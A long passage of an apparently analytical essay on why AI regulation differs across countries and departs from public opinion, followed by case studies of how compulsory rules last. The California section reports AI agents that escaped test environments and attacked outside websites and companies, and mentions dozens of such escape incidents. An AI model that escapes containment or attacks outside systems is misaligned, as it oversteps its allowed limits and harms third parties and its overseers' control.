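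South Korea's highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The AI Act's highest fines are more than a thousand times larger. The South Korean fine applies to companies that fail to notify users, fail to appoint a representative or disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that breaks a safety duty can be fined only if it then ignores such an order. After start-ups and other companies complained that they were not ready, the government promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines could begin in January 2027 at the earliest. South Korea ranks second in the table for whom the law binds, but would rank lower if the table compared the size of fines.

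There is little sign that public demand drove the framework law. South Koreans were the least worried about AI of any public in Pew's 2025 survey, and their trust in their own country to regulate it was at the median. Public anger clearly influenced a different law, which made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The National Assembly passed it about a month after a scandal over such deepfakes in August 2024. That law compels individuals, and voters could easily picture both the victims and the offenders. The framework law, which compels companies to do paperwork about risks few people had heard of, passed with much less attention.

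### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and tells companies to cooperate with government policy. It also lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved, but it includes no fines. When the government presented the bill, it argued that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. So public attitudes played a more visible part in Japan than in South Korea, but the law was meant to reassure people without compelling anyone.

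Japan has no formal compulsion for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions, none of them in binding law. But a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications, where the government once excluded a supplier on national-security grounds by issuing guidance that did not name it. In AI, Japan's procurement guideline makes suppliers of generative AI to the government fill in check sheets on testing and conformity, pass a verification step before release, and repeat that step after a major update. A company that refuses loses the contract, although it breaks no law.

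If this account is right, tolerance for state direction could lead to weaker law on paper, the reverse of the popular explanation. A government has less need for penalties when companies follow its advice, so countries would need strict statutes mainly where companies ignore anything weaker. This would help explain why the tight cultures in the table have no clear tendency toward strict rules.

However, the account rests mostly on one interview, and national character may have little to do with it. Schwab and colleagues report a similar pattern in Chile, where companies at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. In the Emirates, banks follow the central bank's guidance because the central bank licenses them. In these cases the government could put pressure on companies through means such as a contract,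 a licence or the prospect of bad publicity, and any country could use the same methods. Only 41% of Japanese people trust Japan to regulate AI, so general trust in the regulator isn't what makes companies comply.

### China

China has no single AI law. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued in July 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Hundreds of services have done so. A 2024 technical standard has companies test their models on a bank of questions the models should not answer, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

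The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. They can also fine companies under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst violations. In practice a company needs official clearance before it launches, so the Chinese rules come close to licensing, near the top of the ladder of stringency. But much of what they require is political. The list of banned content begins with threats to state power and the socialist system, so a chatbot could meet these requirements and still be dangerous in ways that worry safety researchers.

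The authorities published a draft in April 2023 and took public comments for a month, during which Chinese lawyers, academics and companies criticised it. The final version was noticeably milder. It no longer covered research that companies don't offer to the public, it required effective steps to improve the accuracy of training data instead of requiring the data to be accurate, and it dropped a specific fine. The visible influence on the text therefore came from experts and industry, who pushed for less compulsion.

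The Chinese public's preference for government rule-making on AI could easily be a result of state policy, even though China appears to fit the popular explanation best. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had the strongest preference for government over companies as rule-maker, and the Chinese state exercises the most control. But the government has been expanding its role in AI since a 2017 national development plan, which CERRE regards as the start of a consistent policy, and people in China have few ways to stop it if they disagree. The first table leaves out China because it lacks a Chinese figure for regulatory trust, and one more case would not have settled much.

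### Other explanations for the differences

Authoritarian governments face less organised opposition, but they don't consistently have stricter AI rules. China's rules are among the strictest, while Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates, both in the data protection rules of Dubai's financial free zone. Singapore, which one party has always governed, also relies mostly on voluntary tools. South Korea and the EU's member states have elected governments, and their AI rules bind developers nationally or across the EU. Regime type may explain the purpose of AI rules, such as political censorship, better than their strictness.

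**Industrial ambition.** A government that hopes to build an AI industry has a reason to regulate it lightly. Schwab and colleagues noticed that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding bills in their sample, while most countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. They rightly treat this as an open question, because none of the four bills has become law and a government gives up very little by drafting a strict bill. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form, after universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings and a new administration took office in March 2026.

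South Korea is only a partial counterexample to the idea. It has both a strong industry and a binding law, but the strictest part of the law applies only above the 10^26 threshold. By outside estimates, no Korean company had trained a model that large by mid-2026, so that part of the law applied to none of them at the time, and it is much easier to be strict with other countries' firms. The same might be said of the EU, but its threshold is lower, so European developers are at some risk of crossing it.

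Countries with civil-law systems, which rely on comprehensive codes, might pass general AI statutes more readily than common-law countries, which leave more to courts and existing regulators. The four civil-law jurisdictions in the table (South Korea, Brazil, Japan and the mostly civil-law EU) have an average stringency rank of 4.1, against 6.4 for the other six. The gap is small, and Japan is a clear exception to the pattern.

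Existing institutions probably matter more than legal families. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues found responsible for some part of AI governance, about four in five existed before they had anything to do with AI. Prohibitions are most common in areas such as child protection and election rules, where a law already banned the conduct and was enforced. Britain and Australia already had online safety regulators, so their binding AI rules ended up in that area. Existing institutions explain quite well why two countries with similar public attitudes have rules on different subjects. They explain less well why the EU and South Korea went on to write rules for models, which no existing regulator covered.

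California can bind frontier developers because most of the large American ones are based there, and China can bind Chinese ones, but Kenya and Peru can't do the same. The EU has no frontier developer, but it can bind foreign ones because few would give up a market of about 450 million people. Schwab and colleagues argue that the lack of a frontier developer predicts the shape of a country's AI rules better than factors such as economic size and computing infrastructure. France and the United Kingdom came top of their ranking by those factors, yet neither has written its own binding duty for model developers. Countries in this position mostly regulate the people and companies they can reach, such as banks, platforms and their own civil servants.

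Of the four explanations, this one best matches which governments bind developers, with South Korea as the main exception. But it covers only whether governments are able to do so, not whether they want to. The US government has more frontier developers within its reach than any other government but has not passed a comprehensive law to bind them, even though more Americans expect federal AI regulation to do too little than to go too far.

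## Why do laws depart from what the public wants?

AI laws in the United States clearly lag behind public opinion. Political scientists have measured such gaps for decades, mostly on subjects like welfare and defence, and their results help explain what has happened to AI bills since 2024.

### How closely policy follows opinion

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), studied public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada over several decades. For areas such as defence and health, they took the share of people who said the government spent too little and subtracted the share who said it spent too much. They then estimated an equation of roughly this form for each area:

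change in spending = a + b × (last year's net demand for more) + c × (party in power)

If b is positive, politicians respond to opinion even when the same party stays in office. If only c matters, voters can change policy only by changing the government. Soroka and Wlezien found that b was positive in many areas in all three countries, and generally larger in the United States. They attributed the larger US effect to the separation of powers. Congress can amend or block a president's proposals, while a British or Canadian cabinet usually controls the legislature, so it can ignore opinion until the next election. In a later paper, they used ISSP questions and OECD spending data for 17 countries and found the same general pattern, though its strength depended on each country's institutions.

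Laws probably follow public opinion less closely than budgets do. A government has to pass a budget every year, and it can respond to a small shift in opinion with a 2% increase. But nothing forces a legislature to vote on AI, and it either passes a testing requirement or doesn't. Lax and Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, yet the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The match was better on issues that got more public attention.

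### Whose opinion counts

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a more pessimistic argument in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

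Support from middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the regression also included the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, that coefficient fell to about 0.03, while those for the affluent and the interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens have little or no independent influence and get their way mostly when the affluent happen to agree with them.

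The influence of affluent and middle-income people is hard to separate because the two groups agree most of the time. Their support for policies correlated at 0.78, and a regression has difficulty dividing credit between two measures that similar, especially when both contain error. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the model tends to underestimate the middle group's influence by a wide margin. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups wanted the same outcome on about 90% of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 or so where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, about 11 more times than the middle did, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gilens has replied that many of these disagreements are tiny, and that where the groups differ by more than ten points, policy follows the affluent and hardly follows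 the middle at all.

The finding about interest groups has held up better, as has the simpler finding that the American system resists change of any kind. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time, so the failure of a popular AI bill needs no special explanation. All three measures together account for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

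If affluent people do have more influence on policy, the effect on AI law could be modest. The elite respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey were less concerned with safety than other people but more supportive of government control.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines when business wins political fights, using the rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Voters rarely think about these rules, but managers think about them a good deal because they can lose their jobs in a takeover. Culpepper found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, whether the left or the right was in power.

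Money only partly explained why business got its way. Politicians and journalists deferred to managers because managers knew the subject, and governments often let informal committees full of business people draft the rules. These advantages work best when the public is paying little attention. Executive pay involves the same managers, but newspapers write about it constantly and voters get angry about it, and business had much less control over the outcome.

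Culpepper's evidence consists of detailed case studies in a handful of rich countries, and salience isn't an outside force in them. Companies try to keep an issue quiet when they are winning. Still, the theory makes a usable prediction about AI. Technical knowledge about frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, so those companies should do well while few voters are watching, and less well after a scandal. (Low salience can also help stricter rules, since officials may find it easiest to adopt a foreign standard when nobody is paying attention.)

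In 2025, for example, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which much of the industry wanted, into a huge budget bill. Governors of both parties and child-safety groups noticed it and objected loudly, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### California from the veto to the shutdown proposals

California is the best test of the theory, because the same governor faced similar proposals three times in a little over two years.

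SB 1047 passed both houses in 2024 by wide margins. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have let the attorney general sue developers over serious harm, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law based on model size would miss smaller models in risky uses. He then sought advice from a group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

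SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much milder. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. One was a requirement for outside audits, which legislators removed in the last weeks before the vote. The maximum penalty of $1 million is a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a model that cost $100 million in compute. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

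On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety proposals. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that these were to include a "kill switch" like the one in the vetoed bill. The results came out two months later in an 85-page report, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

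| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | the company, under a duty of reasonable care | the company, in a plan it publishes | the state |
| Outside checks | yearly audit | none | independent testing in training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | company must be able to shut its model down | none | company must have a verified protocol, and the state can order a shutdown |
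| AI that designs its own successor | not covered | not covered | state can cap it |

The 2026 proposals go well beyond the bill that Newsom rejected as badly designed, but they are not yet law. Newsom had recently signed two narrower laws, one establishing a framework for organisations that can assess AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on 1 December he promised to issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for bills that four lawmakers had drafted. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. It remains to be seen whether the legislature will pass anything close to this once companies start asking for amendments, the stage at which SB 53 lost its audits.

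Californians' general views of government are unlikely to have changed much in two years, so their tolerance for compulsion doesn't explain the reversal. The obvious candidate is salience, and Kuang attributes the change to public alarm about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped from their test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. But Newsom also no longer faced a united industry, because several of its leaders had just endorsed a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He was also about to leave office, with a possible presidential campaign ahead and no need to manage California's relations with its largest companies for another term.

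### Bans on superintelligence in Washington and London

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act five days after Newsom's order. It would permanently ban building or deploying a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. Developers would also have to pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a charter from it. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

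The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence is the strictest option and has little chance of passing in the near term. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

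President Trump has rejected measures much weaker than a ban. At the United Nations that week, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race with China that the United States was winning. He had already called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

Business power only partly explains the president's position. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight, and Trump refused. Other parts of the industry, including large investors, want light regulation, so the White House did side with some businesses. But if the government simply did what leading AI companies say, there would have been at least some movement in September. The president's own beliefs about China and regulation probably mattered more, and a president with such beliefs can veto a bill that most voters like.

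On 8 September the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but seldom leads to one. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

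Seventy is about 5% of the members of the two houses, so the letter shows cross-party interest more than strength. It also illustrates Soroka and Wlezien's point about cabinets. The British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and a backbencher's bill that it opposes usually fails for lack of time, whatever voters think.

The government did change its tone. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes a letter that had arrived the day before from the government's own AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. Byrne, an MP who questioned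 Burnham that day, notes that many of the principles had appeared in a committee report a fortnight earlier. Expert advice and parliamentary pressure seem to have moved the government to state a principle, but it is not binding.

### What AI companies spent, and whether AI changes votes

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to their federal disclosures. OpenAI had reported $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though much of that went to issues other than AI.

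Election spending was far larger. It went mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two rival networks supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Meta separately set up super PACs for state races, with tens of millions of dollars.

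According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, who lost, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These two figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.

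A politician might take this as a warning not to write AI bills, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in that district could not reject the idea by rejecting Bores. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that the industry went quieter. By late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had more than $20 million unspent after election day. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

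The evidence doesn't quite show that AI money now hurts candidates. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those supported by the pro-regulation network, which suggests the losses reflect a bad night for Republicans more than voters' views on AI. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC also lost three of the four competitive general-election races it entered, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Outside money often achieves little in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on vote choice in those elections. Money tends to do more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. The threat of a well-funded primary opponent may therefore still discourage lawmakers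 from writing AI bills, though this effect is hard to measure because unwritten bills can't be counted.

The clearest AI-related votes were on data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in its exit polls opposed building one in their community.

### Did the events of 2026 raise salience?

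Politicians and the press were paying more attention to AI by the autumn. Sobel's bill, Amodei's call for a slowdown, Newsom's order and the Sanders-Casar bill all came within about two weeks in September. A researcher caused a brief panic by resigning from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". The governor's office counted dozens of recent incidents of models escaping from test environments.

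It is harder to show that voters are paying attention to AI. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But people can hold an opinion about something they rarely think about. When voters were asked what mattered most in the election, the economy, health care and the war with Iran came top, not AI, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten who can have named any other issue, including AI. Sanders seemed to recognise the problem, telling Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats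 push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

An issue escapes quiet politics when a politician who sides with the companies expects to have to defend that choice in public, even if the issue is not voters' top concern. By that standard, AI safety had escaped quiet politics in California and probably in Westminster. By early December, though, the new attention had produced no binding duty on developers in any of the three places. It had at most changed which proposals governments were willing to discuss.

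### Is broad support a mandate?

Politicians can reasonably defend ignoring the polls, because support for AI rules is broad but may be shallow. About a third of people in the 2025 survey of all 50 states were unsure about federal regulation. Gallego and Kuo found that arguments about cost lower support. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys mostly from 2022 and 2023 and found many mixed or inconsistent views. In Britain, for instance, 60% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% said too much, but 68% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. A minister could interpret those results as a request for action or as a sign that acting would earn no credit.

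Politicians also care about how many people will change their vote over an issue, which depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many are on each side. Suppose that 60,000 voters in a district want an AI safety law and 15,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would vote on this issue alone, passing the law gains 600 votes and loses 750, so a representative who wants to keep the seat will side with the minority. If an accident raises the supporters' 1% to 3%, passing the law gains 1,800 votes, and the representative will side with the majority.

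It is difficult to say which voters would strongly oppose rules on frontier models. Gun owners will vote against gun control, but few people outside the industry will vote to protect a company from a safety audit. The opposition's influence comes more from money than from votes. Shallow public support helps explain why politicians can safely do nothing, but it doesn't show that voters would punish them for acting.

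Voters can also care about issues with low salience. Hardly anyone names aircraft certification as the most important issue facing the country, but a government that abolished it would be in serious trouble after the next crash. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that sensible legislators therefore consider what inattentive voters would think if an opponent or a disaster drew their attention to an issue. On AI, the data-centre votes give some idea of how voters respond once aroused. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally and 48% were strongly opposed. But people who oppose a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills may have no view on model testing.

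The strength of this defence depends on what the government has refused to do. Burnham turned down a ban on superintelligence, but people who say the government does too little are only asking it to do more, and almost any new rule would partly satisfy them. There is some evidence of demand for more drastic measures. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. But it is easy to agree with "until it is proven safe", and the question did not mention any drawbacks. A government that doesn't treat this as a mandate for prison sentences is probably reading its voters correctly.

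The White House has rejected many measures besides a ban, and those decisions are harder to defend. People who worry about AI and people who are unsure about federal rules may disagree on nearly every detail, but people who fear too much regulation were the smaller group in every state, including the most Republican ones.

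## What makes a compulsory rule last once it is law?

The oldest major AI laws are only about three years old, too young to show much about how long such rules last. Governments have imposed compulsory rules on drivers, patients, shoppers and power companies for much longer. Some of those rules became so ordinary that hardly anyone wants to reopen them, while others were gone within months.

### How a law changes its own politics

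Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two mechanisms. A policy gives people resources and incentives, so they may organise to keep it, and it gives them information and cues that affect how they see politics. Social Security, the US public pension created in 1935, did both. It gave older people money and a reason to vote, a powerful association of retired people grew alongside it, and the officials who ran it lobbied to expand it.

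Feedback can also destroy a policy if its burdens unite opponents and nobody has a strong reason to defend it. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation, adopted in 1978, lasted. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, and Congress closed the board that had controlled fares, so a return to the old system would have hurt companies that had adapted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, with support from both parties. Few companies reorganised around it, and later Congresses restored many of the loopholes.

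In Wlezien's thermostat model, a new law reduces demand for more regulation without changing the preferred level, P*. Living with the law can also change P*, an effect called feedback. Suppose people on average want rung 2.5 on the ladder of stringency, and a law takes the country from rung 1 to rung 3. Relative preference, which is P* minus the current rung, goes from +1.5 to −0.5, a mild wish for less regulation. If living with the law raises P* to 3, that wish disappears. If the law annoys people and P* drops to 1.5, relative preference is −1.5, and the pressure to undo the law is as strong as the original pressure to pass one.

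Polls can distinguish the two if they ask about the rule itself. If P* is fixed, about the same share of people should support the rule before and after it takes effect.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

After Sweden's 2002 election, the Green Party demanded a trial of congestion charging in Stockholm in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. The city's Social Democratic mayor had publicly promised there would be no charge. From January 2006, drivers paid about €1 to €2 each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%.

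Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked how people would vote on the charge. These are the shares in favour, leaving out people who didn't know:

| 2004 | 2005 | April 2006 | December 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 34% | 53% | 65% | 67% | 68% |

The city held a referendum in September 2006, after the trial, and 53% voted to keep the charge. Parties that had opposed it won the national and city elections on the same day, but they had promised to respect the referendum result and brought the charge back in 2007.

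Eliasson's data mostly don't support the usual explanation, that people saw emptier streets and changed their minds about the congestion charge. By 2010 and 2011, people's beliefs about how much the charge reduced congestion had fallen back to about their 2004 level, yet support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%. Drivers also seem not to have noticed about three-quarters of the reduction in their own trips.

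Eliasson suggests several other reasons, none of them conclusive. People tend to resist change, so the inertia that worked against the charge before it was introduced helps keep it in place afterward. The feared disasters, such as packed trains, didn't happen. And as the debate went on, more people may have come to see the charge as an environmental measure rather than a tax.

Tolerance for compulsion predicts which individuals dislike congestion charges, since people who dislike them also tend to dislike taxes and speed cameras. But it would not have singled out Stockholm, because attitudes there before the trial resembled those in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge.

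Support can fall again. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support for Stockholm's charge had passed 70% by 2013 but dropped to 60% in 2016, when the city raised the peak charge by 75% and extended the system to a bypass. In the City of Stockholm's survey of residents, *Medborgarenkät 2024 Trafik och resvanor i Stockholm*, 51% called the charge a good measure and 28% a bad one. Excluding the undecided, about 65% were in favour, although they were asked a different question.

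Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Support rose there too, from a low of 27%, but 55% of voters still chose to abolish the charge in an advisory referendum in 2014. Politicians kept it because the revenue was paying for a large package of roads and railways. So a compulsory rule can outlast majority opposition if enough powerful people depend on it.

It matters whether a congestion charge starts before or after the public judges it. Edinburgh held its vote before charging started, and a clear majority rejected the charge, as Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes. New York began charging in January 2025 without a referendum. Support among city voters rose from 32% in December 2024 to 42% the following March, according to WJCW's *Poll* (2025). Voters across the state, most of whom rarely drive into Manhattan, were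 slower to accept the charge, and in June they still favoured abolishing it by 44% to 37%, according to Siena College (2025). The charge was still in force a year after it began.

### Seat belts

Many Americans at first opposed seat-belt laws, as might be expected of a public that values freedom. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 65% opposed making belts compulsory, and fewer than one in five drivers wore them. New York passed the first state law that year. By the 2000s nearly nine in ten drivers supported the laws, and about the same share now wear seat belts. New Hampshire is the only state that doesn't require adults to wear them.

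Massachusetts required seat belts from 1986, but voters repealed the law that November. The legislature passed a new one in 1994, and voters kept it. By then most other states had belt laws and wearing a belt had become normal. Buckling a belt takes two seconds, so the habit is easy to acquire, and people who have it can follow the law without any extra effort.

Car manufacturers helped spread seat belt laws. In 1984 the federal government ordered them to install airbags or automatic belts, but said it would drop the order if states containing two-thirds of the population made wearing seat belts compulsory. The manufacturers spent millions of dollars lobbying states for these laws because they wanted the requirement to fall on drivers instead of on themselves.

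General attitudes to the state would have predicted the early opposition, and perhaps New Hampshire, but not the later acceptance.

### Austria's vaccine mandate

In October 2021, about 40% of Austrians favoured compulsory Covid vaccination for everyone, according to a University of Vienna survey. The government announced a mandate in November, during a surge of infections. In January 2022, 49% were in favour, about three points down from November, and 38% were against (Eberl, Partheymüller and Paul 2022, *Impfbereitschaft und Impfpflicht*). Parliament approved the law that month by a broad majority, and it took effect in February as Europe's first general mandate for adults.

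Police were due to start imposing fines under Austria's COVID vaccine mandate in mid-March 2022. A new health minister, Johannes Rauch, suspended the law a few days beforehand, and nobody ever paid a fine. Medical Xpress' *Austrian COVID vaccine mandate to remain suspended in summer* (2022) reports that a commission of experts had found enforcement disproportionate. Parliament abolished the mandate in July.

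The main problem with Austria's COVID-19 vaccine mandate was that it no longer did much good. In January, 83% of people in the Vienna survey had already had a dose, 12% refused one, and only about 5% were willing or undecided. The Omicron variant was also milder and infected many vaccinated people. Rauch said that 13% of residents would refuse vaccination whatever the law required (Fox News, *Austria scraps compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, measure was suspended in March*, 2022), and that the mandate risked polarising society and could even reduce uptake (Euronews, 2022).

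Austrians' tolerance for this mandate shifted by about 12 points in a month, so a single poll would have been a poor forecast of whether the law would last. The coalition that had passed the law dropped it while still in power.

### When compulsion makes people less willing

Some evidence supported Rauch's worry about uptake. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed the same 2,653 Germans in spring and autumn 2020, before any Covid vaccine was available. Each person rated how far they would agree to be vaccinated, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully), if the government strongly recommended vaccination but left it voluntary, and if the government made it mandatory and checked compliance.

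| Answer if vaccination were mandatory | Spring 2020 | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree (4) | 44% | 28% |
| Agree fully or mostly (3 or 4) | 56% | 42% |
| Opposed (0 or 1) | 29% | 42% |

About two-thirds of respondents agreed to voluntary vaccination in both rounds, but by autumn agreement was roughly 25 points lower when vaccination was described as mandatory. Support for mandatory vaccination fell while daily infections in Germany rose 15-fold, which one would expect to make people more willing. By autumn, 40% of those who had agreed to mandatory vaccination in spring no longer did.

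Schmelz and Bowles found that trust in public institutions, averaged across the federal and state governments, science and the media, was the strongest predictor of willingness. People with trust one standard deviation higher were over a third of a standard deviation more willing under a mandate, and the difference was somewhat smaller under a voluntary policy. Much of this probably reflects stable differences between people. When Schmelz and Bowles compared each person with their own earlier answers, a one standard deviation fall in trust went with a drop in willingness of only 0.10 under a mandate and 0.05 under a voluntary policy. Average trust also stayed high throughout, so it can't explain the overall drop in willingness, which they attribute to growing opposition to enforcement itself.

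Enforcement might reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated for three reasons. They may resent being controlled. An order may also relieve them of the moral question of whether to protect others, and it may suggest that the state doesn't trust them to do so. Survey evidence offers some support for the second reason, since more altruistic people were keener on voluntary vaccination but not on a mandate.

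Willingness also spreads, because people copy each other, and someone who got vaccinated under orders is a weaker example to others. A simplified version of the researchers' model, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Let f be the share of people already vaccinated, and suppose the share who want to be is:

- voluntary policy: 0.30 + 0.6f
- mandate: 0.25 + 0.5f

Under the voluntary policy, vaccination stops rising when the share of people vaccinated, f, equals the share who want to be, 0.30 + 0.6f, which happens at 75%. Under the mandate, only 62.5% want to be vaccinated when 75% are, so the state would have to vaccinate 12.5% of the population against their wishes to match the voluntary result. A mandate can still be worth it if the voluntary figure is too low to stop an epidemic, a case Schmelz and Bowles also include.

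The main weakness is that nobody in the survey faced a real mandate. Respondents could tell an interviewer they would refuse if forced without risking a fine, which in Austria could reach €3,600. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer (2022) estimated that requiring Covid certificates for places such as restaurants raised vaccination in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, but not in Germany or Denmark. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, which reports a third round of the German survey, found that much of the opposition was temporary, especially opposition to voluntary vaccination.

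Attitudes to the state do matter to whether a compulsory rule lasts. Thirty years after reunification, people who had lived under East German state coercion minded enforced Covid measures less than West Germans did (Schmelz, 2020, *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*). This is some of the best evidence that tolerance for compulsion is real and lasting. It also shows that this tolerance is a product of past policy, so policy feeds back into attitudes over a generation or more.

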